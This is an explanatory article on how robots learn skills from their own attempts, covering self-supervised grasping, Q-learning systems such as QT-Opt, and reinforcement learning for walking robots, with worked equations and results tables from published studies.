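# Robots That Teach Themselves by Trial and Error

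## What it means for a robot to teach itself

Some robots learn a skill by attempting it many times, recording which attempts worked and changing their behaviour accordingly. Researchers have used this method to teach robots to grasp objects, open doors, walk and return table tennis balls. It is a form of machine learning, in which programs improve from data. Unusually, the robot has to produce much of its own data by moving things around.

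A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper can teach itself to pick up household objects from a table. A camera above the table takes a picture, and a program picks a spot in the picture and an angle for the gripper. The arm moves over the spot, lowers the gripper, closes the fingers and lifts. A force sensor detects whether anything is between the fingers. The computer stores the picture, the spot, the angle and the result, the arm drops whatever it was holding, and the routine starts again. Every so often, the computer adjusts the program so that choices resembling the successful ones become more likely. The robot is running a routine that people wrote, and does not decide to learn. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a robot follow roughly this routine 50,000 times.

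The policy is the rule that turns the picture into a movement. It is now usually a neural network, a very large formula whose internal numbers the learning procedure adjusts. An episode is one attempt, from the starting scene to success, failure or a time limit, and the reward is the number that scores it. For the grasping arm, the reward can be 1 for a lifted object and 0 for an empty gripper. The force-sensor test that assigns these scores is the success detector. A reset returns the objects and the robot to a starting state. On a cluttered table the arm hardly needs one, because a dropped object usually lands within reach and the arm can try to grasp it from there, but a robot learning to balance a pole needs a reset every time the pole falls.

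Exploration means trying actions whose result is uncertain in order to learn from them. The arm has to explore because it learns only about the grasps it tries. If it fails to pick up a mug by the rim, it still doesn't know whether the handle would work. An arm that always repeated its best grasp so far would stick with the first one that partly worked.

A grasp of this kind is a single decision, but most skills are long sequences of them. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, explain the subject with a table tennis robot. Its policy takes the ball's position and velocity and the arm's state as input, and outputs motor commands. Its reward could combine the success of the hit with secondary criteria such as energy use. Manufacturers typically fix a robot's control rate between 500 and 3,000 cycles a second, so even a one-second swing can go wrong at many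 points.

### Four ways to get a skill

The traditional way to get a robot to perform a task is to program it. An engineer with a good mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings can compute the movements. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) favor planning and classical control where the dynamics are known, and reinforcement learning where they aren't. Classical control offers strong guarantees, but Kober and colleagues note that these often fail when the model is only approximate.

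In imitation learning, a person records demonstrations of the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to reproduce what the person did in each situation. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, lists two advantages: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot runs fewer risks because it copies someone competent instead of experimenting. But the robot can drift away from the situations it was trained on. One mistake can put it in a situation that the demonstrator never got into, and the recordings don't show what to do there, so mistakes compound. Even if each move were independent of the last, a policy that makes the right move 99% of the time would get through 100 moves without an error only about 37% of the time.

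The grasping arm instead learns to predict, from a picture, whether a grasp at a given spot and angle will lift the object. To act, it scores many possible grasps and tries the one it predicts is most likely to succeed. Since the robot's own sensor supplies the labels, this counts as self-supervised learning. The prediction can also be more than a yes or no. Ibarz and colleagues describe robots that learned to predict video from recorded movements that had no rewards attached. A person later supplied a picture of the goal, and the robot searched for movements whose predicted video ended close to it.

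Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. In symbols, it seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many episodes. For a one-shot grasp with a reward of 1 or 0, $J$ is just the success rate, and reinforcement learning and outcome prediction come to nearly the same thing. They part company when an early action pays off late. Suppose a mug stands flush against the wall of a bin, with no room for a finger behind it. Sliding it into the open earns nothing by itself, so a predictor of immediate success has no reason to favour the slide. Reinforcement learning does, because the slide makes the next grasp possible.

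Current systems mix these methods freely. In Communications of the ACM's *Robot, Teach Thyself!*, Alan Fern, who co-directs a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University, says that the most effective training now starts with imitation to build a basic policy and then improves it with reinforcement learning. Programming gets into the mix too. In one scheme that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the robot literally adds a hand-written controller to a learned one:

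$$\pi_{\text{final}}(s) = \pi_{\text{scripted}}(s) + \pi_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation. The script lets the robot move sensibly from the first attempt, and the learned part can in principle correct any error in the script.

So "self-taught" is a relative term. People usually still supply:

- the task, and a workspace that suits it;
- the success test, which can be a small hardware project of its own (for one door-opening robot, researchers used a motion sensor to measure the angles of the door and its handle);
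- some starting skill, often a crude script that collects the first data (the rule of thumb in Ibarz and colleagues is to let the learned policy take over data collection only once it succeeds at least 20% of the time, since a policy that always fails gives the learner no good attempts to compare with the bad ones);
- the resets, or a contraption that makes them unnecessary, such as a bin with tilted edges that keep objects from falling out;
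- the limits, for example mostly top-down movements and a wrist sensor that stops the arm when it presses too hard.

As of that 2021 review, most robot learning experiments had involved one person closely monitoring one robot.

### Why use real attempts, and what they cost

The main reason to go to this trouble is that contact is hard to model. Kober and colleagues report that models of contact and friction remain inaccurate, and that small errors accumulate until the simulated robot behaves quite differently from the real one. A simulation can make a task look either easier or harder than it is. In one of their tasks, a robot bounced a ball attached to a racket by an elastic string. Their first simulations, which included friction, air drag and the string, indicated that the bounces would be very hard to control. On the real robot, the string kept pulling the ball back and the task largely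 stabilised itself, so a team that trusted the simulation might have given up on an easy problem.

Soft objects are even harder to model, since something like a pair of shorts has no fixed shape. Ibarz and colleagues list folding shorts and rearranging a shirt sleeve among the tasks that robots have managed using video prediction learned from recorded attempts.

People can't just label all the good grasps instead. Pinto and Gupta point out that most objects can be grasped in too many ways for anyone to mark them all, and people choose which grasps to mark based on how they think of the object. They mark the handle of a cup, for example, though a gripper could hold the cup in several other places. This makes the data unreliable in a way that is easy to miss, because an unmarked spot may be a bad grasp or one that nobody thought of, and a robot can find out which by trying it.

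The drawback is that every attempt happens in real time, on hardware that costs money. Engineers can run many simulated robots at once, faster than real time. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, refers to "millions of simulations" in the Communications of the ACM article. A single arm making one million real attempts at 30 seconds each would need 347 days without a break. Physical robots have to learn from far fewer attempts, which is possible for simple tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that a robot could learn to open a door or stack Lego blocks in two to four hours of interaction.

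Wear is another problem. The same review describes a grasping policy whose success fell by 5% within as few as 800 grasps on one robot because the fingers had degraded. The policy itself hadn't changed, so wear can make results from different days hard to compare. Robots can also damage themselves, and the reward sometimes encourages this. A table tennis robot, for example, may score well by hitting the ball very hard but shorten its working life.

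A robot also cannot undo a physical attempt. A simulator can restore a saved scene exactly, but according to Kober and colleagues, the table tennis robot can never return to the same starting state. A flying robot also cannot stop in mid-air while its computer calculates what to do next.

### Early self-taught machines

Histories of the field often begin with a pole hinged on a cart, which a controller keeps upright by pushing the cart left or right. Michie and Chambers's BOXES program (1968) sorted the possible states of the cart and pole into a grid of boxes and learned a push for each box from feedback that came only on failure. The cart and pole were probably not physical, since Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, knew of no earlier reinforcement learning controller that had learned on a real pendulum in real time. OBELIX,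 a box-pushing robot, was physical. Mahadevan and Connell, at IBM, described it in 1991, and a journal version, *Automatic programming of behavior-based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), also reports data from a simulator. OBELIX was a wheeled base a foot across that pushed empty cartons around a laboratory. Its sensors produced 18 yes-or-no signals, giving 262,144 possible states, and it had five actions. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, enough to try at most 0.15% of the combinations of state and action, so the robot relied on treating similar states alike. It chose one action in ten at random to explore. Mahadevan and Connell split the job into finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck, each with its own reward. Pushing earned +1 for staying in contact while moving forward and −3 for losing the box. The robot learned all three tasks, though a hand-written program was still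 better at finding boxes, and moving at random did well at getting unstuck. Under the better of two algorithms, OBELIX spent 72 of its 2,000 steps pushing a box when the job was split up, against 35 when it had to learn the whole job at once.

Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also worked on physical robots, because they lacked an accurate simulator. They used the Aibo, a Sony robot dog that universities entered in soccer tournaments. Twelve numbers described its gait, such as the height of the body and the length of the path each foot traces. In every round, a computer made 15 variants of the current gait by nudging each number slightly up, slightly down or not at all. Three dogs shared the work, walking each variant three times and timing themselves between landmarks. If the variants with a higher value of some number were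 fastest on average, the computer raised that number. After 23 rounds, which took just over 1,000 walks and about three hours, the best gait reached 291 millimetres a second. The team's own hand-tuned gait had managed 245, and the fastest earlier learned gait 270. People changed the batteries about once an hour. They had also supplied the starting gait, which mattered a great deal. Random starting gaits led to violent movements and frequent mechanical failures, while a very finely tuned one left the search partly stuck, at 260. The winning gait surprised the researchers, who had assumed that a good trot keeps two feet on the ground at all times, because it was meant to keep each foot down only 43% of the time.

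Kohl and Stone could print everything their robot dogs had learned as a column of twelve numbers. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, and the network keeps changing if the robot continues to learn at work. How do scored attempts turn into a working skill? How does the process fail, and what does failure look like on a machine that can break things? If a robot's behaviour next month depends on attempts it hasn't made yet, how far can anyone predict or supervise it?

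## Learning to grasp by recording what worked

Pinto and Gupta recorded 50,000 grasps using a Baxter, a two-armed robot from Rethink Robotics with a camera on its head and a two-fingered gripper on each arm. People scattered objects over a white table and switched the robot on. It ran for eight to ten hours a day, 700 hours in all, and attempted a grasp about every 50 seconds.

Most of these attempts were random. A program compared the camera's picture with the plain background to find regions that probably held objects, so that the arm wouldn't keep grasping at bare table. The robot picked one of these regions at random and moved its gripper to 25 centimetres above it. It then picked a random point in the region and a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees (turning a two-fingered gripper by 180 degrees gives the same grasp). It closed its fingers at that point and lifted 20 centimetres,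 and the force sensor's reading determined whether the attempt counted as a success. Some grasps failed regardless of aim, because the fingers could close only to 37 millimetres apart and anything thinner slipped through.

The network that learns from these records gets a square patch of the picture centred on the grasp point. The patch is one and a half times as large as the fingertips would appear, so that it includes some of the surroundings. The network has 18 outputs, one for each angle from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of ten, and each predicts separately whether a grasp at that angle would work. A single output giving the best angle would be simpler but would handle many objects badly. If a gripper can hold a box at 0 degrees or at 90, a network trained to give one number may predict 45 degrees, which is across the corners.

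The robot tries only one angle per attempt, so it gets the answer to only one of the 18 questions. Suppose it grasps at 40 degrees and fails. Training then lowers the score for 40 degrees and ignores the other 17 outputs, because nobody knows what would have happened at 130. The quantity that training reduces is

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{18} \delta(j,\theta_i)\,\ell(A_{ji},\, l_i)$$

where $i$ runs over the attempts and $j$ over the angles, $A_{ji}$ is the network's output, $l_i$ is the recorded result and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The factor $\delta(j,\theta_i)$ is 1 for the angle the robot tried and 0 for the rest. Pinto and Gupta also got more out of each attempt by rotating the patches. Turn the picture of that failed grasp by 50 degrees, and it becomes an example of a failure at 90.

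### Success rates and accuracy

The robot's attempts fall into three batches.

| Batch | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40,287 | 8.05% | 3,245 | 37,042 |
| Guided by the learned model | 7,307 | 38.41% | 2,807 | 4,500 |
| Held back for testing | 2,973 | 7.19% | 214 | 2,759 |

Guidance raised the success rate almost fivefold. At the random rate, the robot would have needed about 34,850 attempts instead of 7,307 to collect the same 2,807 successes. At 50 seconds an attempt, guidance saved about 380 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the guided batch included some new objects, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

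Accuracy is a misleading measure on the random data because most of the attempts failed. A model that always predicts failure is right about 37,042 of the 40,287 random attempts, or 92%, but is useless for choosing a grasp. Pinto and Gupta therefore balanced their test set so that successes and failures were about equally common, which lowers the always-failure model's accuracy to about 50%. Their model scored 79.5% on 15 objects that weren't in the training data. A hand-written rule that grasps objects across their narrowest width scored 62%, even with its settings tuned on the test set.

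The 79.5% measures how accurately the model judges grasps, which is different from how often a robot using it would pick something up. Suppose the model is right 79.5% of the time about good and bad grasps alike. Out of 1,000 random grasps, about 80 would work. The model would label 64 of those as good, but it would also label as good about 189 of the 920 that wouldn't work, so only about one in four of the grasps it labels as good would work.

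The robot does better than this because it tries only the highest-scoring grasps. Baxter's arm could miss by a few millimetres, so the robot takes the ten best grasps, checks the points around each, and tries the one whose neighbourhood scores highest. In real trials with one object at a time, it succeeded on 66% of attempts with new objects and 73% with training objects in new positions. Clearing a pile of ten objects took 26 attempts on average, a success rate of 38%.

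### Learning from failures the model didn't predict

In the guided rounds, the robot scored 800 random patches at all 18 angles, which gave it 14,400 possible grasps. It then picked one at random, with higher-scoring grasps more likely to be picked. After each round, the researchers trained the network further on all the data collected, giving the new attempts three times the weight of the old ones.

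Researchers call a grasp attempt a hard negative if the model scored it highly but it failed. Most random failures are easy negatives, such as a gripper closing beside an object, and after a few thousand of them, the network learns little from another. A hard negative is more useful because it shows the network a specific mistake. In one test, the robot failed to grasp a toy gun because the gun was the wrong width for the gripper, though the grasp looked reasonable otherwise.

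After one guided round, accuracy on the balanced test rose from 76.9% to 79.3%, and Pinto and Gupta report that 2,000 guided attempts helped more than 20,000 random ones. They credit the hard negatives. The guided attempts also succeeded more often, but the 20,000 random attempts still contain about twice as many successes, so the number of successes can't explain the difference. The gain itself is less certain, because the test set has only 214 successes. A balanced version that uses each attempt once has about 430 attempts, and the improvement amounts to about ten of them. Two more rounds brought the score to 79.5%, a difference of one attempt. Earlier training on a large collection of labelled photographs mattered far more. Without it, the network scored 64.6% instead of 76.9%.

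Researchers still use hard negatives, though the attempts may now be simulated. *GraspGen* (2025) describes a network that generates grasps. Because it learned only from successful grasps, it tends to propose some that fail. A simulator tests its proposals, and a second network learns from the results which ones to reject.

Letting a model choose its own training data also has a drawback. The robot tries grasps that the model scores too high, and the failures correct those scores, but it rarely or never tries grasps scored too low, so those errors can last indefinitely. A robot that wrongly gives mug handles a low score will collect thousands of attempts on rims and bodies, and its success rate may look excellent. Guided data also leaves out most of the ordinary bad grasps. When Pinto and Gupta trained only on data from the current round, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.3%.

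The same bias turns up in industry. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, trained a model for Amazon Robotics on about 275,000 logged warehouse picks. An older, hand-engineered system had chosen those picks, and about 11 succeeded for every one that failed. A model that always predicted success would be 92% accurate on these picks, so the team instead measured how often the model scores a successful pick above a failed one, which doesn't depend on how common failures are. The model got 90.6% of such pairs right on picks like those it had trained on, but 85.9% on picks the robot had chosen at random. Further training on about 8,500 random picks, 3% of the size of the main set, raised the second figure to 88.1%.

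Some of that gap may exist because random picks are harder to judge, as many of the items lay partly under others. Still, a small amount of random data produced a noticeable improvement. Collecting it has drawbacks in a working warehouse, however. Random picks failed more than twice as often as the engineered system's, and Wang and colleagues point out that a failed pick can damage the item or drop it on the floor, where a person may have to fetch it.

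### Correcting the hand on the way

Pinto and Gupta's robot looked once, chose where to grasp and moved there. If the object rolled or the arm was slightly off, the gripper missed. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, trained a network at Google that could correct the gripper's course during the attempt.

The network takes two pictures, one from before the attempt and a current one with the gripper in view, plus a proposed movement of the gripper. It outputs the probability that moving this way and then closing the fingers will pick something up. An attempt of ten steps gives ten training examples. Each example combines the picture from one step, the movement from there to the gripper's final position, and the result of the whole attempt.

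To choose a movement, the computer generates 64 possibilities, keeps the six with the best scores and generates another 64 that resemble those six. It does three rounds of this, two to five times a second. It then compares the best movement with closing the fingers on the spot. Suppose, for example, that the best movement has an 80% chance of success. If closing now has more than a 72% chance, nine tenths of 80%, the robot closes its fingers. If closing now has a 40% chance or less, half of 80%, the gripper is probably in a bad place, so the robot lifts it clear of the other objects as it moves. If the chance is between 40% and 72%, the robot makes the best movement and looks again.

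Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 grasp attempts. About half were random, and the rest used the latest version of the network, which the team updated four times. People only switched on the robots and changed the objects. The cameras sat at slightly different angles, and the grippers' fingers wore down unevenly. These differences were useful for training because the network never received the camera's exact position and had to work out the gripper's position from the picture.

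The researchers compared four methods on objects that the network had never seen. The first was the full method, with continuous correction. The second, called "open loop", used the same kind of network and the same training data but looked only once, much as Pinto and Gupta's robot did. The third was a hand-designed system with a depth camera, and the fourth moved at random. In one version of the test, the robot made 100 attempts and put each object back after picking it up. This lets a robot pick the easy objects over and over, so in the other version it had to empty the bin. The team repeated that version four times and reported failure rates for the first 10, 20 and 30 attempts.

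| Method | Emptying, first 10 | Emptying, first 20 | Emptying, first 30 | Objects put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 35% |
| Open loop | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Continuous correction | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |

The most informative comparison is between open-loop grasping and continuous correction, because both used the same training data. Correcting the movement roughly halved the failure rate, from 33.7% to 17.5% over 30 attempts and from 43% to 20% when grasped objects were put back. But the samples are small, and the 10% failure rate is four failures in 40 attempts. The hand-designed system got worse as the bin emptied, because its camera, about a metre away, couldn't resolve the small, flat objects that remained.

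Grasping seemed to keep improving as the training data grew. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed 47.5% of the time over 30 attempts, one trained on the first quarter 36.7%, and one trained on the first half 25%. Levine and colleagues caution that the later attempts were also longer and more successful, so these figures combine the effects of more data and better data.

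The robots also found a grasp that nobody had programmed. They held hard objects from both sides, but with sponges and paper tissues they tended to push one finger into the middle and pinch. The robots had practiced only on flat surfaces, and the researchers doubted that the skill would carry over to shelves.

### Learning in a weekend

Few laboratories can run 14 robots for two months. In *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping*, Berscheid, Rühr and Kröger (2019) trained one robot with 23,000 grasp attempts over 60 hours. That was about 35 times fewer attempts than the Google robots made, even though only 3% of the robot's random grasps succeeded. The robot worked in ordinary storage bins, and its gripper often hit them during exploration.

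Much of the saving came from giving the network less to learn. The team used a precisely calibrated depth camera and aligned its image with the robot's coordinates, so moving a grasp by a centimetre moved the matching image patch by a fixed amount. The network had about 450,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the 18 million that Pinto and Gupta trained from scratch on top of their pretrained layers. It could score 96,000 possible grasps in 12 milliseconds.

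The robot also chose its attempts more carefully. The first 1,000 were random. For the next 22,000, it switched between four rules:

- one of the five grasps with the highest scores (9,430 attempts);
- a grasp drawn by lot, with the odds following the scores (8,830);
- a random grasp (2,440);
- the grasp with a predicted chance nearest to 50%, where either result is informative (1,300).

After training, 96.6% of the robot's grasps succeeded when it had to pick ten objects from a bin of 20. All the objects were identical wooden cylinders, the kind it had trained on, so this result isn't comparable with 66% or 80% on a mixed collection of new objects. (Berscheid and colleagues give the Google robots' success rate as 90%, which matches only the first ten attempts in the emptying test.) The robot also picked up various other objects more than 90% of the time when they lay on their own. It reached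 a comparable rate with a bin of cubes only after the team added some attempts on cubes to the cylinder data.

One of their techniques pulls against the idea of hard negatives. After a first round of training, they gave each attempt a weight and trained again. Before scaling, the weight is

$$w = 1 - |r - p|$$

where $r$ is the recorded result, 1 or 0, and $p$ is the success probability that the network now predicts. A success that the network rated at 90% gets a weight of 0.9. A failure that it rated at 90% gets 0.1, so the most surprising failures count least. The team's reasoning was that some surprises come from bad luck or faulty measurements, since success labels are sometimes wrong. But a surprising failure can also be a real mistake that the network needs to unlearn, and the formula treats both alike. The grasp rate went from 95.2% to 96.6% with the reweighting, which is within the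 margins of error that they give.

### Self-supervised grasping in 2026

Few teams today would start training a grasping robot with random attempts, as these projects did. Simulators supply hundreds of millions of synthetic grasps, and teams more often use the robot's own attempts to check and improve a system that already works.

In *Picking Bins Empty*, Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on three car parts for Mercedes-Benz. In the usual industrial method, a person marks good grasps on a computer model of the part, which took 30 to 45 minutes per part in this test. A camera then locates the parts in the bin, and the robot uses the best marked grasp it can reach. This worked on 99.1% of attempts, but the robot got stuck with about half the parts still in the bins because it couldn't reach any marked grasp without a collision. A general-purpose grasping network emptied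 every bin, but only 45.6% of its grasps succeeded.

The team combined the two. When the marked grasps run out, the network proposes a new one. If the system knows exactly how the part is lying, it adds the new grasp to the list for that part. After every attempt, it reads the gripper's width to see whether the part is still there and updates that grasp's record. It ranks the grasps by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for their success rate, known as a Wilson interval. For a grasp that has failed on all of its $n$ attempts, the upper end is

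$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

or 79% after one failure and 66% after two. The system stops using a grasp below 75%, so one unlucky failure doesn't rule it out but two at the start do. An untried grasp counts as 100%, which puts it ahead of one with nine successes in ten (98%). Grasps that have never failed come first, however, so the robot may leave some alternatives untested for good. Töper and colleagues accept this bias on purpose, because a factory loses time with every failed experiment.

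The combined system emptied all 30 test bins. When it started from hand-marked grasps, its success rate was 84% to 92%, depending on the part. The network alone had also emptied the bins, but with far more failed grasps. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the self-learning, and the team says it still needs to run longer tests and tests with individual components removed.

Real attempts matter more for hands with several fingers, where small errors in friction or force can make a grasp slip. In *AutoDex*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a program generate grasps for two such hands and a robot try them on 100 household objects. A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed at least 5 centimetres above its starting height for three seconds. Of 3,593 attempts, 1,912 succeeded. The team then tested grasps on 20 of the objects in new positions and among obstacles.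 Grasps that had passed the physical test worked 76% of the time, compared with 34% for grasps that had passed only a check in simulation.

That is strong evidence that simulation alone still predicts poorly whether such grasps will work. But the robot in this test was looking up stored grasps for objects it had already handled, and the library contains none for unfamiliar objects. Practice hasn't become much faster either, with attempts averaging 48 seconds, close to Baxter's pace a decade earlier. Choi and colleagues did save human time, since 500 attempts needed an estimated 0.2 hours of a person's attention, compared with 9.3 hours when a person steered the hand.

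Nobody can say how far success rates have risen since 2015, because every team uses its own objects, bins and grippers. Even random grasping has succeeded from 3% to about 30% of the time, depending on the set-up. The 2026 survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* finds that the field still has no shared real-world test with a standard set of objects.

### What a single grasp doesn't teach

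All these systems score each grasp by itself, so none of them would learn to slide a mug away from the wall of a bin before grasping it. This includes Levine and colleagues' robots, even though they made up to ten movements per attempt, because each training example treats the path from the current position to the final one as a single straight movement. Suppose the gripper happens to knock a block away from the wall and then comes down on it. The attempt is recorded as a success for moving directly to the final position, although without the knock the fingers would have closed on nothing. The researchers knew that this assumption fails whenever the gripper moves something on the way, but they accepted it because it made training a stable prediction problem. They suggested reinforcement learning as the way to teach deliberate pushes, and a later Google system, QT-Opt, used reinforcement learning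 for grasping.

Useful accidents of this kind also happened in the Mercedes-Benz bins. When the robot was stuck, some failed grasps shifted parts into positions where it could pick them up. The system counts such an attempt as an ordinary failure if the grasp is on its list, and it rules out a listed grasp that fails on its first two attempts.

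## Learning sequences of actions from reward

Suppose a block lies close to the wall of a bin. If the robot grasps it immediately, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it first nudges the block into the open, a grasp succeeds 80% of the time. Any grasp ends the attempt, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it lifts the block. Each nudge subtracts 0.05 because it takes time. Nudging first is better, but an outcome predictor scores the grasp 0.3 and the nudge 0.

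Reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that come later, though usually for less. The total is the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later, so quick successes score higher than slow ones.

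The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the average return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. For the block by the wall,

$$Q(\text{wall}, \text{grasp}) = 0.30, \qquad Q(\text{wall}, \text{nudge}) = -0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.67$$

A robot that picks the action with the highest value therefore nudges first. If the discount $\gamma$ were below about 0.44, the delay would lower the value by more than the nudge raises it, and the robot would grasp straight away.

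The robot has to estimate these values from its attempts. After every step, the computer stores the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the new situation $s'$. It then calculates a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. Here $a'$ stands for any action available in the new situation, and the max picks the one with the highest current estimate. If the attempt ended at this step, the target is just $r$.

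Values spread backwards from the reward. If every estimate starts at 0, the first nudge gets a target of −0.05, which makes nudging look like a small waste of time. Once the robot has grasped the block in the open often enough for that estimate to reach 0.8, the next nudge gets a target of 0.67, without anyone having to label the nudge as good. Until then, grasping has a higher estimate than nudging, so the robot gets this far only if it keeps exploring.

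### QT-Opt

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to grasping, using seven robot arms at Google. Each arm had one ordinary camera looking over its shoulder. At every step, the network received the camera image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open. The robot could move, turn, open or close the gripper, or end the attempt, which could last up to 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for ending the attempt with an object in the air and lost 0.05 for every earlier step.

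Finding the action with the highest value is trivial when there are only two, but a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. Many methods train a second network to propose the best action. The QT-Opt team considered this unstable and instead used nearly the same search as Levine and colleagues, with two rounds of 64 candidate actions. Unlike the score in that earlier search, a Q-value also accounts for what the robot does after the movement. Computing each training target requires the same search to find the highest Q-value, and the team spread this work over as many as 1,000 machines.

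A robot moving at random would almost never lift anything, so the first data came from policies that mostly failed, such as a script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time, and it chose one action in five at random. Over four months the robots made 580,000 attempts. This probably took about 800 hours for each robot, or about 35 seconds an attempt. The paper gives the figure as about 800 robot hours, which would mean one attempt every five seconds.

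The team first trained a network on the stored attempts alone, then ran it on the robots and continued training on a mixture of stored attempts and 28,000 new ones. For the main test, each robot made 102 attempts on objects that weren't in the training data. The team also tested Levine and colleagues' outcome predictor on the same robots.

| Method | Training attempts | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|
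| QT-Opt | 580,000 stored | 87% |
| QT-Opt | 580,000 stored and 28,000 fresh | 96% |
| Outcome prediction | 900,000 from the earlier project | 78% |
| Outcome prediction | 400,000 of QT-Opt's stored attempts | 67% |

The fairest comparison is 87% against 67%, because both networks learned from the same collection of attempts, although the predictor could use only those in which the gripper had closed. The 96% may be slightly low, since three of the 28 recorded failures were successes that the automatic check had missed. The advantage was much smaller when the robots had to empty a bin. QT-Opt succeeded on 88% of the first ten grasps, against 76% for the predictor, but over 30 grasps the figures were 76% and 72%, a difference of about six grasps in 150. Many of the late failures involved small objects in corners that the gripper couldn't reach because the team had limited its movements to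 prevent collisions.

The robots also learned to do things that the team hadn't programmed. They opened the gripper and tried again when an object began to slip, and in one case knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. To test this kind of behavior, the team gave the robots a toy puzzle that didn't fit in the gripper until they broke it apart. QT-Opt got a piece in 19 of 24 attempts and the outcome predictor in 13 of 24, which suggests QT-Opt was better but could be luck. The difference was clearer in a second test, where someone pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the robot's fingers, so the robot had to go after it. QT-Opt still picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the predictor.

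Kalashnikov and colleagues varied the set-up to find out what mattered. These tests used only stored attempts and a shorter training run, so the success rates are lower.

| Network's input | $\gamma$ | Cost per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.9 | 0 | 53% |
| Picture and gripper open or closed | 0.9 | 0 | 58% |
| Picture, gripper open or closed, and height | 0.9 | 0 | 70% |
| Picture | 0.7 | 0 | 28% |
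| Picture | 0.9 | 0.05 | 63% |

Lowering the discount factor nearly halved the success rate, while adding a penalty for each step raised it, even though both are meant to make the robot hurry. A likely reason for the drop is that with $\gamma = 0.7$, a success ten steps away is worth only 0.03. At that distance, good and bad actions have nearly equal values, so small errors in the network can put them in the wrong order.

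### Reusing old attempts

QT-Opt is an off-policy method, so it can learn from attempts made by a different policy, such as the script or an earlier version of the network. This works because the target uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of which action the robot took. An on-policy method learns only from attempts by the current policy and discards them after each update. Kohl and Stone's robot dogs learned this way, and took about three hours to tune twelve numbers. Tuning a network with a million numbers would take far longer, so on-policy methods are now most common in simulation, where attempts are easy to generate.

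Old attempts are useful only if they are varied enough. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues collected steps from two policies that each succeeded about 30% of the time: the script, which always lowered the gripper and then raised it, and a half-trained network that made many kinds of mistakes. Training on 300,000 steps from the script gave a success rate of 20%, and training on 300,000 from the network gave 37%. An equal mix of the two gave 86%. The script's data included good grasps but hardly any cases of the gripper going up too early, and a value function needs examples of both.

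### Learning to walk on real legs

Searching through 128 actions is fine for an arm that moves every second or so, but a walking robot may need a new command 20 times a second. Most walking projects therefore use an actor-critic method. The critic is a Q-function, and the actor is a policy network that outputs an action directly. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. The critic's target then uses the action the actor would take next instead of the max.

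Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an actor-critic method to teach the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk. It learned in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each. As far as the team knew, no earlier four-legged robot had learned to walk through deep reinforcement learning without practising in simulation first. The robot had trained only on flat ground, but it also managed a slope, some wooden blocks and a few steps down in all ten repeats. People had to pick it up whenever it fell or ran out of room.

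Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, pays the robot a bonus for being unpredictable. It maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\right]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. This keeps the robot exploring. It also creates a new problem, because the right $\alpha$ depends on how large the rewards are. If the bonus is too large the robot flails about, and if it is too small the robot settles too early on a poor gait. In simulation, standard test tasks worked with similar reward scales, but the Minitaur needed rewards roughly a hundred times larger. Haarnoja and colleagues solved this by having the program adjust $\alpha$ during training to keep the average randomness at a chosen level.

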